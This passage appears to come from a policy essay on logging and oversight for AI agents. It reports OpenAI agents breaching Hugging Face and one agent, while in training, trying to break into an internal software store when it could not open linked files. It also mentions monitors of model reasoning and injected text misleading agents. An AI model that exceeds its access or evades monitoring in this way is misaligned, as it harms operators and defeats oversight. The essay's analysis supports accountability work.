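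OpenAI also ran these tests without its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. A fair test would use an incident that the monitor's developers hadn't studied.

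However, the incidents probably make it look easier to investigate from the record than it would be for a customer. OpenAI had the full transcripts, the models' raw reasoning and its own security staff. A lender that rents its model may never receive the raw reasoning, and its supplier may delete the rest of the record after 30 days. The lender's investigation would usually be smaller, though, covering one file and a few sessions.

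There is less evidence from customer use. The AI Agent Index lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 products, mostly involving text planted to mislead the agent. Security researchers found many of these weaknesses before anyone reported harm. One user, Summer Yue, lost emails, and the public record of her case consists mostly of her own posts and screenshots. Customers have no general duty to report such events, so the small number of known cases is poor evidence that few occur.

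### Whether low-stakes products need the same rules

Many developers could reasonably object to a comparison with nuclear plants and drug factories. Someone who uses an agent to plan a holiday doesn't need a signed log, and keeping one would store personal data for no good reason. The EU's AI Act similarly limits its strictest duties to high-risk uses. On this view, the empty fields in the Index result partly from applying one questionnaire to very different products.

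The objection is right about uses but hard to apply to products. All 30 products in the Index are for general use, and a lender could use the same platform to write its newsletter and its refusal letters. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat window can answer a question or act on a website, and that users may not expect it to act. The supplier of a platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, so the stakes will go unassessed if each assumes that the other has assessed them.

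The importance of a task also doesn't reliably predict what an agent might do. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents had an ordinary spreadsheet to complete but couldn't open the linked files because it had no internet access, so it tried to break into the internal software store. The attempt failed, and the model was still in training. Still, anyone who had set the level of logging by the importance of the spreadsheet would have kept very little evidence.

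The requirements are better based on what the agent can reach and whether someone can undo its actions. If it can only draft text that a person then copies, a saved conversation is usually enough. If it can send letters, move money or delete files, it needs a log it can't edit, a way for someone to stop it and a named person who answers for it, even in a small firm. The lender could keep hardly any records for an agent that writes its newsletter, as long as that agent can't access the loan files or the tool that sends refusals.
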